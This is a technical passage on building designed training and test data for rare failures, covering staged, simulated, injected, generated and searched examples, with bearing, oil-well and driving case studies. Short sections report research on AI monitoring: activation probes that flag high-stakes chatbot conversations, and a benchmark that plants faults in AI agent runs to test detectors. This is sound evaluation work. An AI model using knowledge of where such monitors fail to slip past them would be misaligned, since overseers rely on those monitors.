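Engineers do not always receive criteria as definite as these. *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with ten people who worked on safety-critical machine learning, mostly in the car and telecommunications industries. Four described a lack of guidelines for selecting data, and selection sometimes followed undocumented habits. Six said that they lacked requirements for variety or criteria for completeness. One was told to collect data "under varying weather conditions" and asked what that meant. Another wanted to know how much of the data should be in darkness, rain or snow, which the weather-by-time table would have specified. Ten interviews cannot show how common the problem is, but the complaints are specific and consistent.

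Five of the ten also found that the safety standards their companies used gave unsuitable guidance for machine learning. One said that ISO 26262, the main standard for safety-related electronics in cars, gives acceptable failure rates for hardware but prescribes only a process for software.

*Article 10* of the EU AI Act, as currently published by the European Commission, sets requirements for the training, validation and testing data of high-risk systems, but no numerical thresholds. The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative", and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. They must also take account of the setting in which people will use the system, and developers must identify gaps in the data and ways to address them. Datasets may meet these requirements in combination even if none does alone, so developers could use production and designed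 data together.

These rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety legislation. For machinery, which includes pumps, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028. A detector that only helps to schedule maintenance may well fall outside the high-risk category, because the amended definition of a safety component excludes functions that serve only efficiency or convenience.

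Technical standards could eventually define what "sufficiently representative" means in practice. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one of the official standards supporting the Act has appeared, and it covers quality management.

Kaakai and colleagues developed their categories for a standard on machine learning in aircraft, which is also unfinished. SAE International and EUROCAE are writing it jointly. In August 2025, their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target publication date. EUROCAE still lists the document as a draft, now with a target of 31 December 2026. For now, most teams will have to choose and defend their own numbers.

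### Failures that nobody listed

A list of failures contains only those somebody foresaw, and making it longer helps only up to a point. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* mentions a catalogue of 1,469 risks for computer vision, all entered by hand, but the world can still change after the last entry. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which were absent from many datasets when they first appeared on the roads, so a detector would generally have classified their riders as pedestrians.

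The objection is correct, and the usual reply is to sample production data as well as using the list. Abrecht and colleagues explain that ISO 21448, a standard on hazards that arise in cars without any component breaking, requires manufacturers to show that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable and to monitor vehicles in use for new risks. Kaakai and colleagues want engineers to study outliers from service and correct the domain where necessary. In their example, heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, which would show that the original limit was too low.

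Reviewing a small random sample reveals common omissions quickly and rare ones slowly. If the pump team reviews 1,000 random records a month, it has a 95% chance of seeing at least one record with an unlisted condition that affects 0.3% of records. For a condition that affects 1 record in 100,000, the chance is only about 1%. Automatically checking every record against the specified limits costs little and can catch some of the rarer cases.

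Neither method will reveal a condition that leaves no recognisable trace in the sensor readings. If sand in the liquid damages bearings and no sensor detects sand, the records may look normal until the pump fails. The team then depends on a technician to open the pump and report what is inside. With that report, the team can add sand to the list of conditions and stage the fault.

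## Ways of producing designed examples

A team has five ways to obtain examples that production will not supply. It can cause the fault in real equipment, simulate it, insert it into a recording of normal operation, write or generate an example, or search existing records for more cases like those it already has. Searching records yields selected production data rather than designed data, but it fills the same gaps in the specification.

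### Staging real faults

The most direct method is to damage a machine on purpose and record its sensor readings, as Bruinsma and colleagues did with milled bearings and bent rotors. A team using this method needs a test installation, spare parts and technicians' time, and gets real readings of a fault whose type and size it chose.

For fault B, the cracked bearing cage, the specification requires 59 test cases at each of three speeds. Technicians can run each damaged bearing at all three speeds, so 59 bearings are enough. If fitting, running and removing each bearing takes half a day, the work takes about 30 working days, whereas collecting the cases from production would take about 30 years.

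A team's tools limit which faults it can create. For *Condition Monitoring of Ball Bearings Based on Machine Learning* (2022), Kahr, Kovács and colleagues drilled holes through the hardened outer rings of small ball bearings. They managed only four hole sizes, from 0.5 to 1.2 mm, and could not drill the inner ring because it was too small.

Danger also limits which examples people can record. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) observe in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* that people who collect robot data mostly record experts completing tasks successfully. Teaching a robot to behave safely in dangerous situations may require recording failures, which could endanger people and robots. A closed course with dummies instead of pedestrians avoids the worst of the danger but is less realistic.

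Staging faults is much cheaper in software because there are no broken parts to replace. *TORAI* (2026), a paper on tracing faults in applications made of many small services, used three standard test applications, including a ticket-booking system with 64 services. The researchers injected six faults, including memory leaks, network delays and lost data packets, into key services of the running applications. They repeated each combination of fault and service three times, which gave 90 failure cases per application but only 30 distinct combinations.

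### Physical simulation

A physical simulator calculates sensor readings from equations that describe the equipment. The team supplies the equations, the dimensions of the parts and a range of conditions, and gets labelled readings from each run. Building the model takes expert time, but further runs need little more than computing time. Simulation can also produce readings for failures that would injure someone or destroy the machine if they were caused on real equipment.

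*3W Dataset 2.0.0* (Vargas, Melo Junior and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of oil-well records from the Brazilian company Petrobras. The collection has 1,119 real recordings from 42 offshore wells, but 937 of them show normal operation or one type of unstable flow, and the remaining 182 cover the other eight types of fault. Engineers therefore produced 1,089 simulated recordings by varying the main parameters of a well step by step in a commercial flow simulator and discarding runs that did not converge on a solution. For a sudden restriction in the valve that regulates production, the collection has 6 real recordings and 215 simulated ones.

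All the simulated recordings come from one model of one well, so the 215 restrictions are variations on one installation. The engineers also simplified some faults. For example, they represented hydrates, ice-like crystals that can block a pipe, as a valve closing at a steady rate. The simulated recordings have no noise and omit data from some sensors, so a detector might learn to recognise the simulator instead of the fault.

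### Steering a simulation towards failures

A team can also put the learned system itself into a simulator to find its mistakes, but random runs may take a long time to produce one. In *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022) trained a controller to brake a simulated car before it reached an obstacle. In the harder of two set-ups, the road had a patch that varied in friction, size and position. After 15,000 training runs, it took an average of 22,252 random runs to find one failure. At that rate, testing the controller with another 15,000 random runs would have a 51% chance of finding no failures.

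Vardhan and Sztipanovits compared two ways of guiding the search. One trains a neural network on data from the later part of the controller's training to estimate the risk of failure from a run's starting conditions. A program then draws many sets of starting conditions at random, which takes almost no computation, and simulates only the set with the highest estimated risk.

The other fits a probability distribution to the starting conditions x of earlier failures, then draws new conditions from it. The distribution is a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell-shaped distributions:

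P(x) = π₁N(x | μ₁, Σ₁) + … + πₙN(x | μₙ, Σₙ)

Each term describes a cluster of failures with centre μ, spread Σ and share π. A combined version alternates between the two methods and refits the mixture whenever the risk predictor finds a new failure.

| Search method | Average runs per failure, uniform road | Average runs per failure, road with patch |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 10,738 | 22,252 |
| Risk predictor | 6 | 36 |
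| Gaussian mixture | 3,991 | 4 |
| Both, alternating | 3 | 5 |

The mixture did poorly on the uniform road. According to Vardhan and Sztipanovits, this happens when the failures recorded during training are far from those of the finished controller. The combined version worked well on both roads. It would need about 300 runs to collect 59 failures on the road with the patch, while random search would need 1.3 million.

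These runs had at most four variables, and a busy street would need far more, so the same speed-up is not guaranteed there. A steered search also does not measure a failure rate, because one failure in five runs reflects where the program searched. A mixture fitted to old failures will rarely produce conditions far from them. Some random runs are therefore still worth the computing time.

### Inserting a fault into real background

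Simulated signals are too clean, but production supplies more than enough healthy recordings, and combining the two gives a designed fault with real background noise. Kahr and colleagues did this with a 3D model of a ball bearing turning at 3,000 revolutions per minute. They simulated 25 one-minute runs, with holes of 0.25 to 1 mm in the inner ring, the outer ring or both, and with no hole for comparison.

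Each ball that rolls over a hole in the outer ring causes a small impact. In this bearing, where the balls press straight outwards on the ring, the number of impacts per second is

f = (N × s / 2) × (1 − d/D)

where N is the number of balls (8), s is the number of shaft turns per second (50), d is the diameter of a ball (4.76 mm) and D is the diameter of the circle along which the balls' centres travel (20 mm). This gives 152.4 impacts per second, or one every 6.6 milliseconds. For a hole in the inner ring, the minus sign becomes a plus and the rate rises to 247.6, so the rhythm of the impacts shows which ring has the damage.

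The simulated vibration was about 100 times as strong as the vibration of a real damaged bearing, partly because the model left out the damping effect of the housing. Kahr and colleagues therefore rescaled it before adding it to a recording of a real healthy bearing. In simplified notation, the combined signal is

x(t) = h(t) + a × s(t)

where h is the healthy recording, s is the simulated fault and a is the scaling factor. They cut the result into pieces of about 41 milliseconds, long enough for six impacts, and converted each piece into an image of how strong each frequency was at each moment. This produced 24,000 images for training and validation, though all of them came from the same 25 runs. On real bearings with drilled outer rings, the trained network scored 60.5% on average, compared with 88.3% for a network trained on real measurements.

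The pump team could insert one fault into thousands of different healthy recordings if the speeds match. At 1,500 revolutions per minute, the same bearing would produce only 76.2 impacts per second, so a fault simulated at 3,000 would be wrong for a recording made at 1,500. Adding the fault signal to a recording is also accurate only if the fault doesn't change the rest of the signal. If a cracked cage slows the pump, for example, the background changes too.

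This bearing model could not produce fault B because Kahr and colleagues replaced the cage with rigid links to save computing time. The team would need a more detailed model or a test-rig recording of a cracked cage. A rig recording would also contain the rig's own background, which the team would have to filter out before adding the fault to a production recording.

### Injected and natural failures of AI agents

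Researchers also insert faults into the records of AI agents, which are language-model programs that carry out a task in many steps. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested methods for finding the step at which a run went wrong. One part of the benchmark contains 126 runs that failed naturally, in which people had marked the decisive mistake. For another part, the researchers planted one fault in each of 188 successful programming runs.

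They planted the faults by editing the record of which steps depended on which earlier ones. In 82 runs, they made a step depend on an outdated version of a file. In the other 106, they removed a link to something the step needed. They kept an unedited copy of every run for comparison.

Zhao and colleagues score the natural and injected failures separately. The best method on each set picked the right step in 45.2% of the natural failures and 30.9% of the injected ones. Random guessing would score 11.9% and 3.2%, so the two results are not directly comparable. If the researchers had pooled the runs, injected faults would have made up 60% of the total because they had planted that many.

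Before they count injected faults as evidence about real failures, Zhao and colleagues require them to pass five tests:

- Each fault corresponds to a documented way in which agents fail.
- A rule based only on how the researchers built the set cannot easily find the faults.
- Injected runs resemble clean runs overall.
- The labels do not depend on any detector.
- People confirm that the planted faults are real faults.

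The 188 runs failed the second test because a rule that looked for the altered link found every planted fault and raised no false alarms on the clean copies. Zhao and colleagues built another set by changing values in the agents' actions, but the results of the first three tests are still undecided for that set, and neither set has had the human check. They therefore use both sets only to study how detectors respond to particular faults. This standard is strict, but without it, a detector that had learned to spot the altered link would have appeared perfect.

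### Written and generated examples

An expert who knows what a fault looks like can draw it. For the oil-well collection, Petrobras experts drew 20 recordings by hand on paper charts, one chart per sensor, and marked where the fault began and developed. Software then converted the scanned charts into numbers. Ten of the drawn recordings show a sudden rise in the share of water and sediment, for which there are only 4 real recordings. The other ten show mineral scale building up in a valve, a fault that had 4 real recordings in the first version of the dataset and now has 36.

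Experts can draw examples without a physical model and with little equipment. But Vargas and colleagues acknowledge that drawing covers only well-known patterns, may reproduce an expert's bias and depends on how well the expert draws. Written examples of abusive messages or dangerous requests have similar limits. A language model can produce far more of them, as in the forecasting study by Jones and colleagues, but they may still lack variety.

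Developers of driving systems use generative video models to produce scenes that would be hard to film. *Xiaomi Auto World Model* (2026) shows generated scenes with tigers and horses on the road. Waymo engineers can control a generated scene through the car's actions, the layout of the road and other road users, or a written description. They can therefore replay a recorded drive with a different decision, for example to see whether the car could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding.

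Developers can also start from a recording of a real rare event. Dashboard cameras capture many such events, but usually only from the front, and many driving models need views all around the car. *OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates the car's path from a dashboard video and generates five side and rear views. It reuses real pixels where it can, since the side views overlap the front view and the rear view shows places that the front camera filmed a moment earlier. It generates the remaining pixels, so some of the surroundings are synthetic even though the hazard ahead is real.

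Liu and colleagues used the results to train an existing driving model further, then tested it in a simulator on scenes with work zones, cyclists, unusual vehicles and complex intersections. The original model collided in 58.8% of the scenes. Five retrained versions, each with a different mixture of extra data, collided in 0% to 11.1%. Liu and colleagues report that generated views helped nearly as much as real ones. The percentages are consistent with only about 18 test scenes, in which case 11.1% is two collisions. Even the weakest retrained version achieved most of the best version's improvement in overall driving score, so the choice of extra data seems to have mattered less than the retraining.

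### Searching production records

If the model has already failed on some real inputs, a team can search a large collection for similar ones. In *Data-Centric Debugging*, Singla, Chegini and colleagues (2022) tried this with a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They focused on 160 classes that were difficult even for accurate models, and collected photographs that the network had misclassified. They used 1,031 of these as seeds for the search and held out another 719.

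The pool came from the photo-sharing site Flickr. For each class, the researchers searched for its name and synonyms and took up to 30,000 results per term. They removed photographs too similar to any test image, which left 952,022. They used the search terms as labels, but many labels were wrong because a search for a snake also returns pictures without one.

A second network converted each photograph into a list of numbers that summarises its content. Singla and colleagues measured how much two photographs differed by adding up the squared differences between their lists. For each seed, they selected the 46 most similar photographs with the same label, for a total of 47,426. They added these to the original training set, retrained the classifier and tested it on the 719 failures they had set aside.

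| Photographs added to training | Accuracy on the 719 held-out failures | Accuracy on ordinary test images, same 160 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 62.89% |
| 47,426 chosen at random within the classes | 20.17% | 63.91% |
| The whole pool of 952,022 | 23.09% | 49.22% |
| 47,426 similar to the seeds | 29.62% | 64.62% |

The starting accuracy is 0% because the set contains only photographs that the original network got wrong. A retrained network makes somewhat different mistakes, so it will get some of these photographs right whatever new data it is given. The benefit of the similarity search is therefore better measured against the random photographs, and is about 9 percentage points. Adding the whole pool gave worse results on the held-out failures and badly reduced accuracy on ordinary images, probably because of the wrong labels.

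The held-out set was necessary because accuracy on the seeds themselves rose to 36.28%, and testing only on them would have overstated the improvement on new failures of the same kind.

The same procedure works on production logs, which can be searched quickly once the records have been converted into numbers. Singla and colleagues searched a million images in about 5 seconds. Logs can also be searched by rule, which doesn't require an earlier failure. Xu and colleagues could write rules for cut-ins and construction zones because Waymo's software had already labelled the objects in its driving logs and tracked their movements.

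A search can find only cases that occurred, and six months of pump records contain about three cases of fault B. An archive covering ten years at the same rate would contain about 60, so it is worth checking whether the plant kept its old recordings before anyone deliberately cracks cages to produce more examples.

### What the label records

Designed faults come with labels, which saves the work of diagnosing them afterwards. For the real oil-well recordings, experts proposed labels, a committee reviewed them and a curator approved the result, whereas the simulator labelled its output automatically. But the label on a staged fault records what somebody intended to do, and the actual fault may be different or absent.

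A drilled hole, for example, may not match its description. In tests by Kahr and colleagues, one of the real bearings with a 0.9 mm hole gave poor results, and they suspected a flaw in the drilling. They note that the angle or position of the drill can vary, and that drilling can leave a burr on the metal. The pump bearings of Bruinsma and colleagues had a similar mismatch, in the form of accidental marks.

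An injected software fault may have no effect. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), a set of faults in cloud systems, uses Kubernetes, which manages applications across many computers and can repair some problems automatically. The procedure first confirms that the system is healthy, then injects the fault and checks that the expected symptom appears. If the symptom doesn't appear, the procedure starts again from a clean system, and after three failed corrections it leaves the case out. Without this check, some records of a working system would be labeled as faults.

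Timing can also make a label wrong. If a cage cracks halfway through a recording, the first half should be labelled healthy, and signs of the fault may develop gradually after that. For most fault types, the oil-well labels therefore distinguish normal operation, the transition and the established fault. Labels for generated examples also need checking, because requesting a cyclist in fog does not guarantee that the cyclist is visible.

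The safest approach is to store the intended fault, the inspection findings and the sensor readings separately. For fault B, a technician would measure the crack before fitting the bearing and again after removing it. If there is no crack, the label is wrong. If there is a crack but the vibration looks normal, the case should stay in the test set as a real fault that may be hard to detect.

### Choosing a method

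Staging is probably the best starting point for fault B, because the parts are small and a simplified simulation may leave out the cage. The team could then insert the recorded faults into healthy production recordings to get more varied training examples. If a fault would wreck the pump, the team would start with simulation instead.

| Method | What the team needs | Main cost | Failures it can reach | Main weakness |
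|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staging real faults | Equipment it can safely damage | Parts and technicians' time | Those that tools can cause safely | Few machines, and damage that may differ from natural wear |
| Physical simulation | Equations and dimensions | Building the model | Dangerous or destructive ones, if the model includes the cause | Simplified physics and clean signals |
| Inserting faults into real background | Normal recordings and a simulated or recorded fault | Matching the fault to its background | Those that add to the normal signal without changing it | Traces of the editing |
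| Writing or generating examples | Experts or a generative model | Checking the results | Anything that someone can describe | No guarantee that the example is realistic |
| Searching production records | A large archive, with known failures or clear rules | Reviewing and labelling the results | Only those that have already occurred | Too few cases of very rare failures |

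## Checking that designed failures resemble real ones

A technician can confirm a staged bearing's label by finding the intended crack, but a bearing with a sawn crack may vibrate differently from one whose crack grew over months of use. To check whether this matters, the team can train a detector only on designed failures and test it on real ones. If it does about as well as the same kind of detector trained on real failures, the designed failures contain what a detector needs to learn. Kahr and colleagues ran a check of this kind with simulated holes in bearings and found a large gap in performance.

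The second detector is needed to identify why a score is low. If a detector trained on staged cracks catches 60% of real ones, the staged cracks may be unrealistic, or the real ones may be hard to detect. If a detector trained on real cracks catches 95% of the same test cases, the staged cracks are probably the problem. If it also catches only 60%, better staging is unlikely to help much. The two detectors should use the same algorithm and similar numbers of examples.

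### When only a few real cases exist

Six months of production yields about three cases of fault B, too few to train a second detector. The team should keep all three out of training and use them for the check, because they would add little to a training set of staged faults and are the only evidence of what a real fault B looks like. The team should report the result with a confidence interval. The table shows the lowest detection rate consistent with each result at 95% confidence.

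| Real cases in the test | If the detector catches all of them | If it misses one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 14% |
| 10 | 74% | 61% |
| 20 | 86% | 78% |
| 59 | 95% | 92% |

Catching all three real cracks is therefore weak evidence that the staged cracks are good enough. Missing two or three would be much stronger evidence that they are not, because if real cracks were as easy to detect as staged ones, a detector that catches 95% of staged cracks would miss at least two of three real ones only 0.7% of the time.

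If the team changes its staging after seeing the result, it needs new real cases for a fair second check. It can also test the method on fault A, if technicians can stage both faults similarly. Production supplies about 600 real cases of fault A in six months, enough for the full comparison. Success with fault A would be indirect but useful evidence about fault B.

### Artificial and natural damage in the Paderborn bearings

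In an early example of the full comparison, Lessmeier, Kimotho and colleagues at Paderborn University in Germany recorded 32 ball bearings of the same type (*Condition Monitoring of Bearing Damage in Electromechanical Drive Systems*, 2016). Six were healthy, 12 had artificial damage and 14 had damage that had developed as they ran.

The researchers made the artificial damage by cutting trenches 0.25 mm long and 1 to 2 mm deep with electrical sparks, drilling holes 0.9 to 3 mm wide, and roughening 1 to 4 mm of the raceway with a hand-held electric engraver. They suspected that the trenches and holes had unnaturally sharp edges. The engraver left a shallower, irregular surface that looked more like natural pitting.

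To produce natural damage, the researchers ran 108 bearings with thin oil and a heavier load than usual. Eighteen developed damage. Most of it was pitting from metal fatigue, and the rest was dents from debris. No one shaped this damage, but it grew unusually fast and on a test rig, so it may still differ from wear in service.

The researchers then mounted each bearing in a motor-driven rig and recorded the motor current and the vibration of the housing. They trained seven algorithms, including decision trees, neural networks and support vector machines, to classify a bearing as healthy, damaged on the outer ring or damaged on the inner ring. An eighth classifier took a majority vote of the seven.

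In the first test, they trained the classifiers on one healthy bearing and six with artificial damage, and tested them on another healthy bearing and ten with natural damage. In the second, they used only healthy and naturally damaged bearings. They trained on three bearings of each class and tested on two others, in ten different combinations. The table shows the accuracy of the best classifier in each case.

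| Damage used for training | Damage used for testing | Motor current | Vibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | Natural | 60.9% | 75.0% |
| Natural | Natural | 93.3% | 98.3% |

The second test was easier partly because a third of its recordings came from healthy bearings, compared with one in eleven in the first, and the best classifiers recognised every healthy recording. On damaged bearings alone, accuracy using motor current was 57.0% in the first test and 90.0% in the second, and accuracy using vibration was 72.5% and 97.5%. The different proportions therefore do not fully explain the gap.

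The best vibration classifier trained on artificial damage never confused a healthy bearing with a damaged one. Its only mistakes were about where the damage was, and it assigned 55 of the 100 outer-ring recordings to the inner ring. In this test, training on artificial damage was therefore enough to detect damage but not to locate it. The evidence for detection is thin, though, because the test included only ten damaged bearings and one healthy one. Detecting all ten supports a detection rate of at least 74%, and a single healthy bearing provides almost no information about false alarms.

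The result also depended on the algorithm. On vibration data, three of the eight classifiers did better after training on artificial damage than after training on natural damage. The neural network, which the researchers had not tuned, scored 65.5% after training on artificial damage and 44.2% after training on natural damage. A team that tried only this network would have concluded that artificial damage made the better training data, which is a good reason to run the check with several algorithms.

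Natural examples did not guarantee success either. When Lessmeier and colleagues added bearings with damage on both rings, the best accuracy on vibration data fell from 98.3% to 91.3%. They did not try the reverse, training on natural damage and testing on artificial damage.

### Simulated bearing faults in 2025 and 2026

Braig, Mauthe and Zeiler (2025), in *A Study on the Use of Simulation Data for Data-Driven Fault Diagnosis*, tested both directions with simulated faults. They measured three types of roller bearing on two test rigs, at two speeds and two loads. For each set of ten recordings they measured, they simulated a matching set of ten one-second recordings. Their simulator treats each impact as a blow to a mass on a spring, which then vibrates and comes to rest. They fitted the mass, stiffness and damping to a measured outer-ring fault, so even the "simulation only" results depend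 on some real data.

The networks had to distinguish healthy bearings from faults of the inner ring, outer ring and rolling elements. These are the results for a convolutional network, the most accurate of the three types they tried:

| Training data | Accuracy on simulated recordings | Accuracy on measured recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 97.3% | 59.7% |
| Measured | 43.3% | 92.0% |
| Simulated, then measured | 55.3% | 92.8% |

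Guessing would score about 25%, so the network trained on simulation had clearly learned something useful. But it scored 97.3% on new simulated recordings and did badly on measured ones, so testing on designed data alone would have missed the problem.

Training on simulated data and then on measured data worked slightly better than training on measured data alone. The benefit was larger when measured data were scarce. With two recordings of each combination instead of ten, adding simulated data raised one network's accuracy from 72.9% to 80.6%, but another's by only 0.2 points. Simulated faults can therefore be a useful addition to real ones even when they are a poor substitute for them.

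The 92.0% is probably somewhat too high. Braig and colleagues divided the recordings at random, so the training and test sets could contain recordings of the same physical bearing. They also seem to have introduced the measured faults deliberately. If so, the study compares simulated faults with deliberate damage and does not test natural wear.

A simulation did considerably better on an easier task. In *Development of Bearing Fault Detection Models using Multibody Simulation Training Data*, Giraudo, Di Maggio and colleagues (2026) used a network only to classify a bearing as healthy or damaged. They simulated a large industrial bearing with 38 rollers, including the movement of its rings and cage, at nine speeds and one load. They trained the network on 697 simulated samples and tested it on 3,851 measured ones from a bearing of the same model, with pits 2 mm wide machined into the rings.

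The network detected 84.5% of the damaged samples and raised false alarms on 8.8% of the healthy ones. Most of the missed faults were inner-ring damage at low speed, when each roller hits the pit too gently to stand out. The false-alarm rate is far too high for continuous monitoring. At 1 million records a month, it would produce about 88,000 false alarms, while the pump's specification allows 10.

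Giraudo and colleagues did not train a network on measured faults, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall comes from the simulation. Their results may also depend on how they scaled the measured features, which was by subtracting the average and dividing by the spread. In their data, 63% of the measured samples came from damaged bearings, whereas a working pump produces almost only healthy records, so the same scaling would give different values.

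In the third study, *Digital Twin-Driven Adaptive Sim-to-Real Alignment via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used simulated faults alongside real ones. They tested their method on recordings from bearings that other researchers had run until they failed. These recordings include the faint early signs of a fault, which machined damage usually lacks. All the healthy training examples were real, and the team varied the share of real examples among the faulty ones.

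When 10% of the faulty training examples were real, the model classified 81.7% of the test recordings correctly, compared with 90.7% when 70% were real. At 10%, it recognised only 69.0% of ball faults and 72.8% of inner-ring faults, and about 35% of the recordings it classified as healthy were faulty. Wang and colleagues attribute this to having too few real faults to define the boundaries between classes. The mix of real and simulated data may also have contributed. All the healthy examples were real while 90% of the faulty ones were simulated, so the network could have learned to associate the background of a real recording with health.

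They also measured how much simulated and real faults overlapped after a network had converted them into features. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical), the overlap was at most 0.04 for every fault. They trained a second program to shift and rescale the simulated features, which raised the overlap to between 0.48 and 0.96. Accuracy was 88.1% with this method and 82.0% with a standard alignment method.

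How useful the simulated faults were also depended on the machine. Before any further training, a network that had learned from simulated faults produced less useful features than a network with random settings for one public set of bearing recordings (86.1% against 89.1%), but more useful ones for a slow, heavily loaded bearing of the kind used in cranes (78.0% against 74.4%). A successful check on one machine is therefore limited evidence about another.

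### Oil-well events from three sources

The oil-well collection from Petrobras, called the 3W Dataset, puts real, simulated and hand-drawn events side by side. Vargas and colleagues give these counts for version 2.0.0, published in 2025:

| Type of event | Real | Simulated | Hand-drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 594 | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden rise in water and sediment | 4 | 114 | 10 |
| Unwanted closure of the safety valve | 22 | 16 | 0 |
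| Severe slugging (regular, violent surges in flow) | 32 | 74 | 0 |
| Flow instability | 343 | 0 | 0 |
| Rapid loss of productivity | 11 | 439 | 0 |
| Sudden restriction in the production valve | 6 | 215 | 0 |
| Mineral scale in the production valve | 36 | 0 | 10 |
| Hydrate in the production line | 14 | 81 | 0 |
| Hydrate in the service line | 57 | 150 | 0 |
| Total | 1,119 | 1,089 | 20 |

Real examples are scarcest for the types of failure that are simulated most often. A detector trained on the 215 simulated valve restrictions could be tested on at most six real ones, and detecting all six would support a detection rate of at least 61%.

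When Petrobras released the first version of the dataset in 2019, *A realistic and public dataset with rare undesirable real events*, by Vargas, Munaro and colleagues, proposed a benchmark to measure whether simulated and drawn events help a detector recognise real ones. A participant chooses either the rise in water and sediment or the mineral scale, and trains a detector on each of seven combinations of real, simulated and drawn events: each source alone, each pair, and all three together. The participant tests each detector on one real event left out of training, and repeats the procedure until every real event has served as the test.

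Each test takes equal numbers of samples from before and after the event begins. The main score is F1, which combines precision P and detection rate R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A detector that flagged every sample would have a precision of 0.5 and a detection rate of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.67. An F1 near 0.67 is not evidence that a detector works.

The design makes good use of a few real examples by using each for both training and testing, in different rounds. However, the benchmark works as described for only one of the two event types. The rules call for examples of both types from all three sources, but mineral scale has no simulated examples, so only three of the seven mixtures are possible. The other type has only four real examples left in version 2.0.0, and an average over four rounds is very uncertain. The 2019 article gives the rules but no results, so the benchmark does not yet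 answer the question it was designed for. A pump team could still copy the procedure with its own real, staged and simulated faults.

### A monitor trained on model-written conversations

The same check works for text. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained a monitor to recognise conversations in which a language model's answer could lead to serious harm. The monitor was an activation probe, a small classifier whose inputs are the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes text. Another language model, GPT-4o, generated all the initial training examples.

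The first examples relied too heavily on particular words to signal high stakes, so the researchers had GPT-4o invent situations and then write messages about them in different tones, lengths and languages. They also removed examples in which words such as "minor" or "trivial" made the correct label obvious. They tested the probe on six existing datasets, five of which consisted of natural text such as medical notes and chatbot conversations.

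The average AUROC was above 0.91. AUROC is the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At a 1% false-alarm rate, however, the best probe detected only 43% of high-stakes conversations. The best of the much larger language models that the researchers tried as monitors detected 55%, so some of the difficulty comes from the task itself.

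Adding 32 examples from the test datasets' sources to the training data noticeably improved the probe. Even with 256 of these examples, a probe trained on both the original data and these examples did better than one trained on these examples alone. Simulated faults helped in a similar way in the study by Braig and colleagues.

The test was probably easier than real use. GPT-4o labelled both the training and test conversations, and McKenzie and colleagues removed those it rated as ambiguous. A probe that had learned GPT-4o's own criteria for high stakes would therefore have scored well. The researchers checked some labels by hand and found substantial agreement, which reduces this concern but doesn't eliminate it.

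Later work compared generated examples with real ones more directly. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes to recognise high-stakes situations, harmful replies, or replies that follow the user's instruction. Four language models wrote the generated examples, and the tests used 14 sets of conversations from existing sources. Some of these sets contain templated or model-written replies, so "real" here means taken from the test's own source.

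Probes trained on real examples of the matching kind approached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. Those trained on generated examples levelled off between 0.84 and 0.96, and more examples of the same kind did not close the gap. When a language model wrote the generator's instructions after seeing real samples, the final AUROC rose by up to 0.23. A team that does this should use different real samples to check that the generated examples resemble real ones.

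Results differed widely between kinds of conversation, which the averages did not show. With 590 generated examples, the probes for harmful replies reached 0.97 on one set of everyday dilemmas but only 0.74 on a set that included attempts to provoke a chatbot. Checkervarty also found that training a probe on one kind of high-stakes conversation prepared it almost fully for the others, whereas training on one kind of instruction-following failure helped much less with other kinds. The check therefore needs real cases of each kind the specification lists, especially when the kinds have little in common.

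### Appearance and the features that decide the label

The most important check is whether the features that separate failures from normal operation in the designed data also separate them in real data. People often judge designed data by looking at it, or by asking someone to pick out the real record, but appearance is a poor guide to whether the data will train a good detector.

Designed data can differ visibly from real data and still be useful for training. In the study by Giraudo and colleagues, the simulated vibration had sharper and more regular peaks than the measured vibration. But the strength of the peaks rose and fell in the same pattern, and the network detected most of the real damage. Braig and colleagues suggest that leaving out noise and slipping might improve training, because the network would see each fault's ideal pattern, but they have not tested this.

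Data can also look realistic but still mislead. A fault inserted into a recording made at a different motor speed might look convincing on a chart, but its impacts would come at the wrong intervals. The messages GPT-4o wrote read naturally, but the probe trained on them classified a harmless question about leaving through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes. When the researchers removed the word "emergency", the probe classified the question correctly.

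A deciding feature is useful only if the model's inputs include it. Braig and colleagues deliberately gave their networks measures of the signal's size and left out frequencies. The convolutional network received each one-second recording as a series of 30 values per measure. For one of their bearings, with 12 rollers and a speed of 1,000 revolutions per minute, the formula for impacts on the outer ring gives about 78 per second, too many for 30 values to show their rhythm. The simulator reproduced that rhythm, but the networks could not use it, which may partly explain the low scores on measured faults.

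For fault B, the pump team can ask its engineers which features a cracked cage should produce and look for them in the three real cases. A crack would probably disturb the vibration once per turn of the cage. In the small bearing that Kahr and colleagues simulated, the cage turns about 19 times a second when the shaft turns at 3,000 revolutions per minute. If the real cases show a disturbance at the cage's rate and the staged ones don't, the team should change how it makes the cracks before making more.

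## Preventing the model from learning the source instead of the failure

Suppose the pump team makes 1,000 recordings of fault B on a test rig and adds 1,000 healthy recordings from working pumps.

| Source | Healthy | Fault B |
|---|---|---|
| Test rig (designed) | 0 | 1,000 |
| Working pumps (production) | 1,000 | 3, kept for checks |

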